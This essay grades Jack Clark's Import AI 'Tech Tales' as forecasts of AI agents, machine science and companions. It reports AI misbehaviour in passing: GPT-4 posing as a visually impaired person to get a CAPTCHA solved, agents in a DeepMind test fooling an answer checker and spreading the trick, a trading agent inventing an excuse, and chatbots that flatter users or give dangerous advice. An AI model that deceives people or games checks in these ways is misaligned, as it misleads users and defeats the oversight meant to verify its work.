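# Jack Clark's "Tech Tales" read as forecasts of AI

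## What the Tech Tales are and how fiction can be checked as a forecast

Jack Clark is a British former journalist who co-founded Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models. He was born in Brighton and took a degree in English literature and creative writing, according to a Chinese-language profile, 字母榜's *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026). He reported on data centres and distributed computing for The Register, a British technology site, and later on AI for Bloomberg. In August 2016 he quit, telling a colleague in a message that AI was "more important than anything else". The colleague read it out on a podcast ten years later (The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*). Clark became policy director at OpenAI, then left to help found Anthropic. By June 2026, when the magazine Reason interviewed him, he headed the company's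 new Anthropic Institute, which studies what AI does to society. Throughout, he has written Import AI, a weekly newsletter that summarises and comments on new AI research. In *About*, Clark puts its readership at 70,000 and lists "writing science fiction stories in Import AI" among his hobbies.

The Tech Tales are short stories that close most issues of Jack Clark's newsletter. They usually run a few hundred words, and many open with a year and a place in brackets. Clark does not offer them as predictions, but anyone writing a scene set in 2025 in the winter of 2016 had to decide what 2025 would contain. Most of the early dates have now passed, so those choices can be compared with what happened.

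### How the form changed

Clark began running fiction in *Import AI* in issue 17, in November 2016, after readers voted for something "crazy&weird" at the end of the newsletter. The first piece is one long paragraph about an unlit Chinese factory in 2025, where software agents redesign the assembly line and invent new products. It has no characters and reads rather like a specification. The next week's piece has characters and dialogue, and is about an architect in Seattle in 2020 who demonstrates a house whose walls change colour to match the client's jacket. A reader, Jack Galler, wrote the tale in issue 19. The heading was "Crazy&Weird" until issue 21, which replaced it with "Tech Micro Tales", soon shortened to "Tech Tales".

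Ten years on, in *Import AI 480* and the issues just before it, the tales have titles and end with a note listing Clark's inspirations. For a story about children who compete at running simulated cities, he credits Iain M. Banks, Hermann Hesse and SimCity. The bracket at the top is often less specific than it was. One tale from autumn 2026 still gives a year (2035), another gives only "the 2040s", and a third replaces time and place with a description of a kind of AI system. This makes recent tales harder to check than the early ones, although the inspiration note helps by showing where an idea came from. Some issues carry no fiction, such as issue 477, which ran a lecture instead.

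### What Clark says the stories are for

Clark has explained the fiction several times without mentioning forecasting. When the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about the idea that present AI systems are conscious, in Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025), Clark replied that he agonises over this and that his stories are "me grappling with this question". Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, introduced one story as an attempt to think through what a good "singularity" might look like, meaning a period in which machines drive progress faster than people can follow.

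Clark thinks fiction often gets at deeper truths and hopes the tales make readers consider what AI will do to society, according to *The weird AI future*, a summary of a conversation that Anthropic recorded with him. Yespress' profile *Jack Clark* quotes him describing the tales as "messages in a bottle" that he throws out of an AI lab, but it does not give the origin of its quotations.

Accuracy doesn't help a story meet any of these aims. A writer worried about machine consciousness will choose the scene that conveys the worry most sharply, whether or not it is likely, and a warning works best if what it describes never happens. Clark also knows what a proper forecast involves. He told Cowen that few people outside the AI labs have written down predictions about AI and watched them fail.

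### Taking a tale apart

A story can still be checked if the reader splits it into three parts: the year in the bracket, the technical premise and the social consequence. The year is when the scene happens, so it sets only the latest date by which the machines must exist, and they could be years old by then. The technical premise is what the machines can do. The social consequence is what people, firms or governments do as a result, and it deserves a separate judgement because a technology can arrive on schedule even if nobody uses it as the writer imagined.

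Each part yields one or more claims that later events could show to be true or false. Each claim gets one of six verdicts: happened by the date, happened later, happened in part, did not happen, not yet due, or too vague to judge. Another reader could defend different verdicts. "Happened by the date" favours cautious writers, because a scene set in 2035 gets the best verdict even if the technology arrived in 2024 and the date was wrong by eleven years. A tale that gives no year can be right or wrong only about what happens.

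Galler's tale is small enough to show the whole procedure. A woman is walking through a city in 2020 when her playlist ends, so she photographs the street and her own face. Her phone combines the photos with her heart rate, a tweet about her lunch and the rainy weather, and composes a piece for Spanish guitar to suit the moment. She gives the piece a thumbs up and will never hear it again.

This was a bold date given the state of AI music. A few weeks earlier, Clark had reported on a University of Toronto system for writing pop songs, whose output reminded him of the muzak "a sentient elevator might hum to itself". He noted that AI had struggled to keep a melody coherent over many bars.

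By April 2020 OpenAI had released Jukebox, which produced whole songs, complete with blurry singing. It needed about nine hours to render one minute of music, so nobody was going to stand in the rain waiting for it. Ordinary users could get a passable song in a minute or so only with services such as Suno and Udio, in 2023 and 2024. Here are the verdicts:

- **Software composes a new song for a listener on the spot:** happened later, by three or four years.
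- **The music responds to the listener's body and surroundings:** happened in part. By 2020 an app, Endel, was adjusting ambient soundscapes to heart rate and weather, but a soundscape is some way short of a song, and the app did not study faces or tweets.
- **The phone does it with a GAN** (a pair of neural networks, one making fakes and the other trying to spot them): did not happen. The song generators that caught on relied mainly on other designs, transformers and diffusion models.
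- **Listeners drift away from songs they can replay:** did not happen. People in 2020 streamed recordings, and mostly still do.

None of the tale's predictions had fully come true by the date it gives, but the one-sentence summary "in 2016 a story foresaw AI music" makes it sound like prophecy.

### Why a list of hits proves little

Import AI had reached issue 480 by autumn 2026, which implies more than 400 tales. If one in ten came true by luck, there would be over forty successes, and an article about the best ten would make the tales look uncannily accurate. Because of this selection effect, almost any prolific writer seems to have foresight when the misses are left out.

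Measuring how often the tales were right requires a run of tales that nobody chose for being right. One page of the *Import AI* archive holds issues 21 to 30, from December 2016 to February 2017, and Clark ended each issue with a story.

| Issue | Year and place | What the scene depends on | Checkable claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2022, Beijing | One AI system watches and manages a whole city | Yes |
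| 22 | 2019, New York | A firm's tangled AI programs order mountains of butter | Yes |
| 23 | 2025, Europe | A protester steers tiny painting robots with a headset | Yes |
| 24 | 2022, Reykjavik | A neural network produces something like dreams | No |
| 25 | 2019, the Baltics | A fake celebrity's fans lend their accounts to an AI | Yes |
| 26 | 2035, the Moon | A virus fills a base's software with moral dilemmas | Yes |
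| 27 | 2025, New York | AI traders for shops and power firms bargain together | Yes |
| 28 | 2023, Ankara | Spambots learn from the people they talk to | Yes |
| 29 | 2025, Beijing | Drones scatter listening chips over an embassy | Yes |
| 30 | No year, London | Software negotiates the sale of a company | Yes |

Nine of the ten tales give a year, nine make at least one checkable claim, and eight do both. Seven of those eight had reached their date by December 2026, and the moonbase tale's date is 2035. The Reykjavik tale makes no checkable claim because it depends on a scientist's impression that a network's imagery shows "something beyond randomness", and it is hard to think of an event that would confirm or refute that.

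This standard is lenient. The butter story passes because such a fault could be discovered, but a claim that something happens once, somewhere, is easy to confirm and nearly impossible to refute. Ten tales from one winter are also a small sample of the 400, and the share with dates would probably be lower if the sample included more recent tales, whose brackets are looser.

Another problem is that three of the ten tales extend an item from the same issue of the newsletter. The embassy's chips follow a report on a University of Michigan processor that measured 7.1 square millimetres and ran on 288 microwatts. Clark joked that people might one day find such chips in their shoes. The protester's headset follows a paper in which a person steered robots by eye movements and brain signals. The watchful city follows a demonstration by DeepGlint, a Chinese startup whose software could track more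 than 40 people at once. In cases like these, engineers had already done much of the inventing, so if the forecast comes true, Clark mostly deserves credit for guessing that the technology would spread.

Vivid detail also misleads. Each detail a writer adds makes a scene easier to picture but less likely to occur, because all the details have to come true together. If five details each have a 70% chance and are independent, the chance of all five is 0.7^5, or about 17%. People tend to judge the fuller story more probable anyway, a mistake psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy. Grading claims one at a time avoids this mistake but is somewhat generous. Galler, for example, gets partial credit even though nobody had an afternoon that matched every detail.

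Clark worked at OpenAI when the tales began and has helped to run Anthropic since. In *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) calls himself both a narrator of what is happening in AI and an agent behind it. When one of his stories about AI comes true, he may have seen unpublished work, or his own colleagues may have built what the story describes. This doesn't change the verdict on the story, but it makes a hit weaker evidence of foresight than it would be from an outsider.

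### Clark's literal forecasts

Clark also makes ordinary predictions, and he told Cowen he has "consistently underestimated AI progress". One example is in issue 16 of the newsletter, published a week before the fiction started. The investor Keith Rabois was betting that AI would soon write articles and screenplays that readers could not tell from human work, and Clark thought this unlikely in the short or medium term. By 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 was writing short news stories that people could barely distinguish from ones written by humans.

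Clark may be too hard on himself in saying "consistently", though. In issue 21 he bet that by December 2017 faked images would dominate the world alongside fake written news, which was years too early.

In March 2025, Clark was asked how fast the US economy would be growing in ten years. He gave 3% a year as his low case and 5% as his high case, against a recent average of about 2.2%. He had heard far higher numbers but was more cautious because of the physical world. He had just read a paper on robot hands in which the best success rate was 60%, and he did not want a robot butler that unreliable holding his baby. His forecast can't be checked until 2035.

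His figures have since changed. In October 2026 he described a modelled scenario in which US GDP reaches $44 trillion by 2030 if AI can do a broad range of tasks on its own and spreads quickly. Output in 2025 was roughly $30 trillion, so this would take growth of about 8% a year. Real growth would be near the top of his old range if the $44 trillion includes inflation, and above it if the figure is already adjusted for inflation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026) called the wider economic payoff uncertain.

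Clark's best-known forecast comes from a Politico interview, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted in *8th March 2025*. He expected companies to build AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. It would be able to work through every interface and reason on its own over long, complex tasks.

That window is now open, and he looks right about intellect. In issue 480, Clark reports that the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. The system had a complete proof on its third day, which passed a check by proof-checking software. He looks less right about interfaces. On Realtime-Bench, a set of games and web tasks that keep running while the player thinks, the best model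 passed 36% of them, while the stronger models reach 70% or 80% when the clock stops for them to think. As of December 2026, the fair verdict is "happened in part", with a few months left in the window.

Several newer forecasts are not yet due. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026) reports four from a May 2026 talk in Oxford:

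- people and AI together make a Nobel-level discovery within a year;
- companies led by AI earn millions within 18 months;
- two-legged robots assist workers within two years;
- AI may be able to develop its own successors by the end of 2028.

Issue 478 contains a more modest but better specified forecast. It concerns ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. The best score rose from zero in May 2026 to 18.5% that autumn. Clark expects models to have saturated the test by the end of 2027, by which he means a very high score, with some allowance for flaws in the test. This forecast has a measure, a deadline and a rough definition of success, whereas a tale has at most a year in brackets.

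Clark's largest claim is that the singularity has already begun. He made it on 17 October 2026 to economists and officials at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in Bangkok. Part of his evidence was that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had correctly answered 49 of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. That was its final score, after it flagged some of the experts' own answers as wrong and the experts confirmed the errors. He also cited FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems on which the top score had risen from 2% to 94% in about two years.

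Whether he is right depends on the definition. In issue 480 he defines the singularity as when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. Mathematics arguably fits that already, since people now spend their time decoding proofs that machines found. Most other sciences do not fit it yet, and Clark gave some of the reasons, including too few laboratories and instruments to test what a billion virtual scientists might propose. "Happened in part" seems about right. The writer Vernor Vinge, whom Clark quoted, meant something stronger in 1993, a point at which "our models must be discarded", whereas Clark still presented a model of US GDP to 2030.

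## Tales of AI agents that negotiate, hire and do science

In February 2017 Clark ended issue 30 with a tale about two executives, Earnest and Reginald, who meet in a London boardroom to discuss Earnest's bid for Reginald's company. Each man has an "evaluator", an AI agent that advises him and bargains for him. (An AI agent carries out a task over many steps by acting on software, people or other systems.) The men squabble briefly, then Reginald says "Leave it to them", and they stare at each other while the evaluators search for legal loopholes and weak arguments.

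Some of the software can infer what a person really wants from their past deals. Earnest's firm has also spent more on agents, which have worked for months to estimate what the business is worth. Once the evaluators settle the terms, both men need a translator AI to read them. The systems then start merging the companies and advertise for temporary publicists to write the announcement and designers to draw a new logo. Earnest suggests going to the pub because this will take hours.

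The tale gives no year, so the verdicts below take December 2026 as its date, nearly ten years after Clark wrote it.

| What happens in the tale | Verdict |
|---|---|
| AI agents agree a price with no human help | Happened by the date |
| Spending more on agents gets a better deal | Happened by the date |
| Agents advertise paid work for people | Happened by the date |
| People need an AI to read a contract that AIs wrote | Happened in part |
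| Executives let agents settle the sale of a company | Did not happen |
| Software merges two companies within hours | Did not happen |

### Agents that bargain

Software agents were haggling before Clark wrote the tale. In 1996 Anthony Chavez and Pattie Maes of MIT built Kasbah, an online market where agents bought and sold goods for their owners. But a Kasbah agent could do little more than raise or lower its price on a schedule. The evaluators in Clark's tale argue with each other, which software couldn't do before language models.

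A much closer match is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a trial with 69 of its staff in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each person then got an agent with $100 to spend. For a week the agents posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Afterwards the staff brought in the actual goods, which included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls.

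Anthropic secretly ran four copies of this market at once. In the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In two of the others, each person had an even chance of getting Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model, instead. In those two markets, Opus sold items for $3.64 more on average than Haiku got for the same items. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. These are big differences, since the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect.

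Clark was right that better agents get better terms, but he didn't foresee that the losers might not notice. People rated the fairness of Opus deals at 4.05 and Haiku deals at 4.06, on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Reginald turns down an offer because his evaluator advises him to, and someone with a poor evaluator might never find out that its advice was poor.

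The agents also made mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Another, while arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a late reply and said it had been busy moving house. A false excuse like this is funny between colleagues, but a false statement in the sale of a company can undo the contract.

All this bargaining took place in ordinary English, so the verdict on translators is only "happened in part". Clark expected machines to draft terms in a form people couldn't follow, but language models write more readably than most lawyers. Many people now ask a chatbot to explain a contract, but usually one that lawyers wrote.

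### Who still makes the deal

A market in second-hand bikes among volunteers is very different from a company takeover. There is no public record of a board leaving the sale of its company to software. Doing so would also cause Reginald a legal problem, because the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgment. That is hard to reconcile with "Leave it to them", although he does have the terms translated before he agrees.

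In 2025 Clark expected people to keep negotiating deals. On Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked him which desk jobs AI would affect last, and he picked certain kinds of sales. "We don't send Claude to sell Claude, yet," he said, even though Claude could probably write the pitch. He thought people wanted to do business with other people, and that large automated organisations would make their deals through "human proxies". This is nearly the reverse of the tale, in which the machines bargain and the humans in the room are there only for show.

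There is no public sign that Claude now closes Anthropic's own contracts, so the remark may well still hold for Anthropic, but it looks weaker as a general rule. About nine months after he made it, Claude was selling Anthropic employees' ping-pong balls in a trial, and 46% of those who answered the question said they would pay for such a service. Perhaps people want to deal with a human when the deal is large but would rather not for a $12 item. Economists also expect the bigger change to take a while. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), written in the month of the trial, says that agents able to plan and carry out long tasks with little oversight "may be deployed across the economy" in the coming decade.

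### Agents that hire and spend

Agents had begun to recruit people well before 2026. In 2023 outside testers had OpenAI's GPT-4 ask a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. The model pretended to be a person with poor eyesight, and a researcher helped it use the site. In February 2026 a website called RentAHuman opened so that agents could book people for errands. The tale's forecast counts as correct because software is offering work and people are taking it, even though an errand is a smaller job than a publicity contract.

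Agents also spend money on their own work. FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs released in November 2026, measures how well they do it. Clark describes the design in *Import AI 481*. For each of 21 tasks, such as training a model to generate screenshots, an agent gets a few sample answers, twelve hours on an ordinary computer and a wallet holding $10, $50 or $200, which it can spend on computing power and data. It then submits a working model, which the benchmark scores on test cases the agent has never seen.

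A human researcher gained 56 points on average with $10 and 66.1 with $200. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the AI systems, gained 45.4 and 58.8, so with $200 it did slightly better than the human did with $10. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model whose weights anyone can download, gained 25.5 and 29.6. The extra $190 added more than thirteen points for Opus but only about four for Kimi, which supports the word "some" in the headline of EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026).

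Clark reads the result as evidence that AI systems can "creatively sub-contract", and expects a machine economy in which they hire each other. That seems to overstate the result, because an agent that rents a processor for an hour is just buying a service. The benchmark doesn't require it to brief anyone, judge their work or dispute the bill, all of which the systems in the tale have to do once the publicist sends in a draft.

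Agents do much worse when they have to earn money as well as spend it. SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026) describes a trial by Andon Labs in which 15 AI-run businesses started with $1,000 each, and all had lost money after 77 hours. The source is a page of AI-written summaries, so the details may be unreliable. GPT-6.2 Astra reportedly lost the least, $89 on average, by buying no advertising, though it also made no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model to bring in any revenue, and it still lost $203 on average.

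### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025 this "time horizon" was about an hour. METR's original chart showed it doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart in November 2026 with much longer and more open-ended tasks. They report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that progress is still rapid but getting harder to measure. At the old pace, the horizon would have grown to about 32 hours in those twenty months. This is how long the task would take a skilled person, and the agent may need far less time.

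In the tale, agents spend "the past few months" valuing a business. If that means three months of a skilled person's work, it is roughly 500 hours, about nine doublings from the one-hour level of March 2025. If each doubling takes four months, agents would reach that level in early 2028.

The trend itself looks solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. A measured horizon of 10 hours could therefore be anywhere from about 4 to 23 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects more fundamentally that real work is messier than a benchmark. He compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google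 had published on work inside their own companies, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

An agent could also have a time horizon of 500 hours and still be bad at valuing companies. Valuing a company is more like designing a test than fixing a bug, because nobody can check the answer right away. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports.

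The end of the tale, at least, has come true for Clark. In *Import AI 441* (Clark, 2026), he describes setting a group of research agents to work from a coffee shop in January, then hiking into the hills while they read thousands of papers and wrote reports for him.

### Agents among themselves

Clark has also written about agents with nobody to serve. Issue 110, from 2018, ends with messages from propaganda bots on an island with no people. The bots observe their surroundings and tailor their propaganda to them, so they ask the island's only residents, birds, "Is your neighbor STEALING your EGGS?"

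This tale is a joke with no date, but it rests on two guesses about agents. The first is that software will look at a scene and write persuasive text to fit it, which any leading chatbot can now do. The second is that such software will not be smart enough to notice when its work is pointless. That guess is mostly wrong, because a 2026 model with a camera would probably work out that nobody on the island could read.

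The tale also got the audience wrong, because when agents did start writing for non-humans in large numbers, their readers were other agents, which could answer. In *Into the mist*, an essay in *Import AI 443* (February 2026), Clark describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an agent access to everything on its user's computer. On the day he looked, popular posts discussed whether agents should treat Claude as a god, what it is like to be switched from one underlying model to another, and security holes in OpenClaw. There were also cryptocurrency scams. Clark compares Moltbook to a Wright brothers demo because it had tens of thousands of agents, while earlier experiments had involved tens or hundreds.

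He may have been too quick to assume the posters were machines. The security firm Wiz soon found that about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that nothing stopped a person from posting as an agent.

A Google DeepMind experiment is better evidence that agents change each other's behaviour. Clark reports in *Import AI 472* that the researchers gave 100 agents 71 mathematics problems and a shared library of solutions. After the group had honestly solved 37, one agent found a way to fool the automatic checker. The trick spread through the library and by message, and within 27 minutes the checker had accepted false solutions to the other 34. Only 9 agents readily used the trick and 5 more gave in after hesitating, while 24 refused and raised the alarm. Most never noticed, because the problems ran out so fast. The bots on the island can't influence each other this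 way, since none of them reads what another has written.

Two ideas from the boardroom tale return in the Moltbook essay. Clark asks what will happen when agents start offering people money for tasks, which they already do in the tale he wrote nine years earlier. He also expects people to need translation agents to follow what machines say to each other. His new worry is whether these "emissaries" will stay loyal after long conversations with other agents; in the tale, neither Earnest nor Reginald wonders whether his translator might be misrepresenting the terms.

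### People who explain what machines discover

The tale that closes issue 482, from November 2026, is written as a memoir from 2033. Under the Sentience Accords, a fictional treaty, machines may not use anything they discover until humans can fully explain it. This is manageable at first, but then machines start using their discoveries to design new instruments, and those instruments to make further discoveries, so people have to understand every step. By the 2030s, the highest achievement in science is a good explanation of what a machine has found.

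The explainers learn by walking through buildings that represent machine ideas. The narrator once walked six miles through corridors shaped like the path of plasma in a fusion reactor, with wind in place of the magnets. At the end, the explainers begin to suspect that the newest building is teaching them to think like the machines.

It is too early to judge the main claims, but their source is clear. In his inspiration note, Clark cites "the machine math papers that have proliferated this year" and guesses that people may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding them than the machines spent writing them. A tale in issue 473, set in 2032, is about the same profession. Its narrator traces the work back to the mathematical discoveries that machines made in 2026, and quotes the dismay of two real mathematicians, Cédric Villani and Terence Tao.

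STOC, a leading conference on theoretical computer science, had already begun requiring authors to explain their work. Every paper submitted for 2027 must come with a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which a listed author, who must be human and visible on screen, explains the work. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the conference requires this because AI lets people write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers can reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600 papers, up from about 800 in each of the past two years, and received 1,665, according to STOC's public list.

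The deadline for papers was 2 November, so these rules were in force before Clark published the tale. They are also much weaker than his treaty. STOC's *Call for Papers* allows authors to use AI if they disclose it, and requires them to post each paper publicly before the deadline. Anyone can therefore build on a result, with or without a machine, before its author has explained it to the reviewers, whereas in the tale the explanation has to come first.

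If many scientists spend their days explaining machine discoveries in 2033, Clark should get little credit for predicting it, because someone who merely assumed that 2026 would continue would have written much the same. We can judge how much credit a correct guess deserves by comparing how likely a gifted forecaster and a plodding one were to make it. With made-up numbers, the gifted forecaster might have had a 50% chance of predicting bargaining agents in 2017, and the plodding one 10%. The gifted forecaster was then five times as likely to guess correctly, so the correct guess is decent evidence of a gift. For the explainers of 2033, the chances might be 95% and 85%, a ratio of about 1.1, so a correct guess would be almost no evidence of one.

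The boardroom tale doesn't deserve the full five, since Kasbah had shown the basic idea twenty years earlier and the tale sets no date by which it must come true. Still, no program in 2017 could have conducted the argument it describes, whereas mathematicians were already struggling with machine proofs when Clark wrote the newer tale, set in 2033. The newer tale's treaty would be an impressive forecast if it came true, because no government forbids machines to use what people can't explain, and commercial pressure works against such a ban.

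## Tales of AI companions and of what people owe to machines

An AI companion offers friendship, comfort, play or advice about life. Clark wrote little about companions when he began writing fiction. Issues 17 to 39, from November 2016 to April 2017, contain 23 tales, and in none of them does a person befriend a machine, confide in one or grow up with one. In the tale about runaway butter orders, a home assistant keeps a developer company at 2 a.m., but when he swears "Jesus", it mistakes the word for a name and searches his contacts. Two of the tales come close to depicting a companion, and the years given in them have passed.

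### A robot on the nightstand and a mother on the wall

Clark's story in *Import AI Newsletter 39* takes place in a San Francisco Bay Area bedroom in 2025. A robot on the nightstand wakes its owner and asks about last night's drinking. A human friend in Tokyo is speaking through the robot, which she controls with a virtual reality headset. She has a new tattoo of the robot because she has landed a sponsorship deal. She will also dress up as the robot and say "Only as lonely as your imagination!" to strangers in the street.

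The tale's best guess was its sales pitch of a gadget for lonely people, which came true by the tale's date. In autumn 2025 a startup called Friend spent more than a million dollars on New York subway advertisements for a pendant that listens to its wearer and sends back chatty messages. The tale's robot did not come about, since people who want to hear from a friend in Tokyo use a phone.

Clark's odder mistake was to put a human inside the robot. Three issues earlier he had written a tale, also set in 2025, in which a language model presents a company's results and an angry investor demands the human finance chief. So he could imagine software talking with investors, but he gave the person in the bedroom a human to talk to. People in China had been using Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce for company since 2014.

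The other tale, from issue 33 in March 2017, is about grief. In a funeral home near Boston in 2022, a son learns that a fire has destroyed his mother's will. An older video survives, but someone saved it in the wrong format, so the funeral home has used AI to fill in the missing detail. The woman on the wall is not quite his mother, so he has the effect turned off and watches a blur of pixels with her voice crackling over it.

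This came from a paper that Clark covered in the same issue. The paper described a neural network trained to store a picture in very little data and then redraw it from a general idea of how such things look. At 97-fold compression, the redrawn pictures of high-heeled shoes lost their heels. Clark guessed that the same fault would be much worse in a face, and by the tale's date he had been proved right. In 2020, users of PULSE, a Duke University tool for sharpening blurred faces, found that it turned a pixelated Barack Obama into a white man. In the tale, neural compression tools are also everywhere by 2022 and are slowly spoiling the internet's old photos and songs. That did not happen, because websites mostly kept to ordinary compression.

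Some real mourners have wanted much more than the face that Clark's character switches off. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian whose girlfriend Jessica had died eight years before, simulated her on Project December, a website running on OpenAI's GPT-3. Nieman Storyboard's *The Simulation of Jessica* finds hints of closure in their chats, and moments when he seems close to delusion. In 2022 mourners at the English funeral of Marina Smith, a Holocaust educator, put questions to her on a screen and saw answers she had recorded while alive. Software only chose which clip to play. That avoids the objection in The Common Reader's *My Mother the Griefbot*, that the dead person might never have given the answer the algorithm produces. Clark's character seems to have the same objection to a face. But one man's reaction in a story is too vague to judge as a forecast of how people grieve.

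### How many people use companions, and what it does to them

In a July 2025 AP-NORC poll, 16% of US adults said they had used AI for companionship, as did about a quarter of those under 30. Figures for teenagers depend heavily on the question. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 that spring and found that 72% had tried an AI companion at least once, many of them probably out of curiosity. Early in 2026 the Pew Research Center asked the narrower question of whether teenagers had gone to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, and 12% said they had.

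Old people use companions too. In issue 24, in January 2017, Clark wondered whether people would treat a home assistant differently if it could move, and suggested putting moving and stationary ones in a retirement home to find out, a good idea that he never turned into a tale. That same month an Israeli company, Intuition Robotics, unveiled ElliQ, a tabletop robot for older people that swivels and nods as it talks. Fortune (2026) interviewed an 88-year-old widower in Beacon, New York, who has had one for about four years. It greets him in the morning and plays games with him. Saslow (2026), in *To stay in her home at 85, she let in AI robot ElliQ*, tells of Jan Worrell, who lived alone on a remote stretch of the Washington coast and needed time to get used to hers. The people in these stories plainly like their robots. New York's Office for the Aging, which gives the robots away, reported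 a 95% reduction in loneliness in 2023, but that number is hard to take seriously without a comparison group.

Controlled studies give a more complicated and perhaps less cheerful picture. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues found that a short chat with an AI companion eased loneliness about as much as a chat with a person, and more than watching YouTube did. That effect was measured over minutes. In a longer study in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had 981 adults use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation. The differences between these groups were small. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, but they had chosen how much to use it, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The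 study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

The largest benefit comes from a system built for treatment. In a Dartmouth trial published in 2025, 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder either got access to a chatbot called Therabot for four weeks or went on a waiting list. Among those with depression, Therabot users improved by 0.85 to 0.9 standard deviations more than those on the waiting list, which is a large effect. But a waiting list is easy to outperform, because people on it know they are getting no treatment.

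None of these studies could provide much evidence about rare harm. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT then had, but only one or two people in a sample of 981, too few for any statistical test to detect.

### Toys that answer back

Clark has wanted a companion for his own child. On Cowen's podcast in March 2025, he imagined telling the child, "Oh, I wish you could talk to your bunny occasionally". The bunny would entertain the child while he made dinner or put the dishes away. He thought lots of parents would do the same. Okemwa, in *Anthropic's co-founder claims "AI teddy bears" could make parenting easier*, adds that Clark saw the toy as an addition to human friends and would limit its use.

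Something like the bunny was already on sale. In December 2023 a startup called Curio announced Grok, a plush rocket that used OpenAI's technology, and pitched it as an antidote to technology, according to NextDraft's *With Friends Like These*. By 2025 Curio had three such toys at $99 each. In The New York Times' *They’re stuffed animals, they’re also AI chatbots*, a writer who tried one told it about age spots, and it replied that the two of them were "dot buddies". The writer decided then to keep it away from the children at home. Clark wanted a toy that could hold a child's attention, but this parent disliked how well the toy did that.

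Other toys failed more crudely. Project Liberty's *The hidden dangers of the AI toy boom* (2026) describes a plush toy for children aged three and under that would discuss China and Taiwan. In November 2025, testers at PIRG, a US consumer group, got a teddy bear called Kumma to explain where to find knives and to talk about sexual fetishes. OpenAI cut off the maker, which was selling the bear again within weeks. University of Cambridge researchers watched 14 young children play with Gabbo, one of Curio's toys. When a child told it "I love you", it answered with a reminder to follow the guidelines. These toys have worked badly, but Clark's guess that parents would want them is holding up better.

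### Lawsuits and a supervised therapist

In June 2024 Clark published a tale in *Import AI 377* in which people in a focus group describe their dreams. One person dreams of a television that knows their search history, asks how they liked a deodorant, and then interrupts to say that they stink. In his note on the tale's inspiration, Clark mentions the emotional attachment people feel towards AI systems. Real chatbots have mostly erred towards flattery instead. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said.

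On 14 October 2026 eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had done in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. More than a dozen private suits also allege harm. OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. The states still have to prove their case, and it is much harder to show that a chatbot caused a death than to show what it wrote.

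A tale Clark published the next month, in issue 480, describes one answer to this kind of failure. A machine works as a therapist, a second machine supervises it, and thousands of people audit the second machine.

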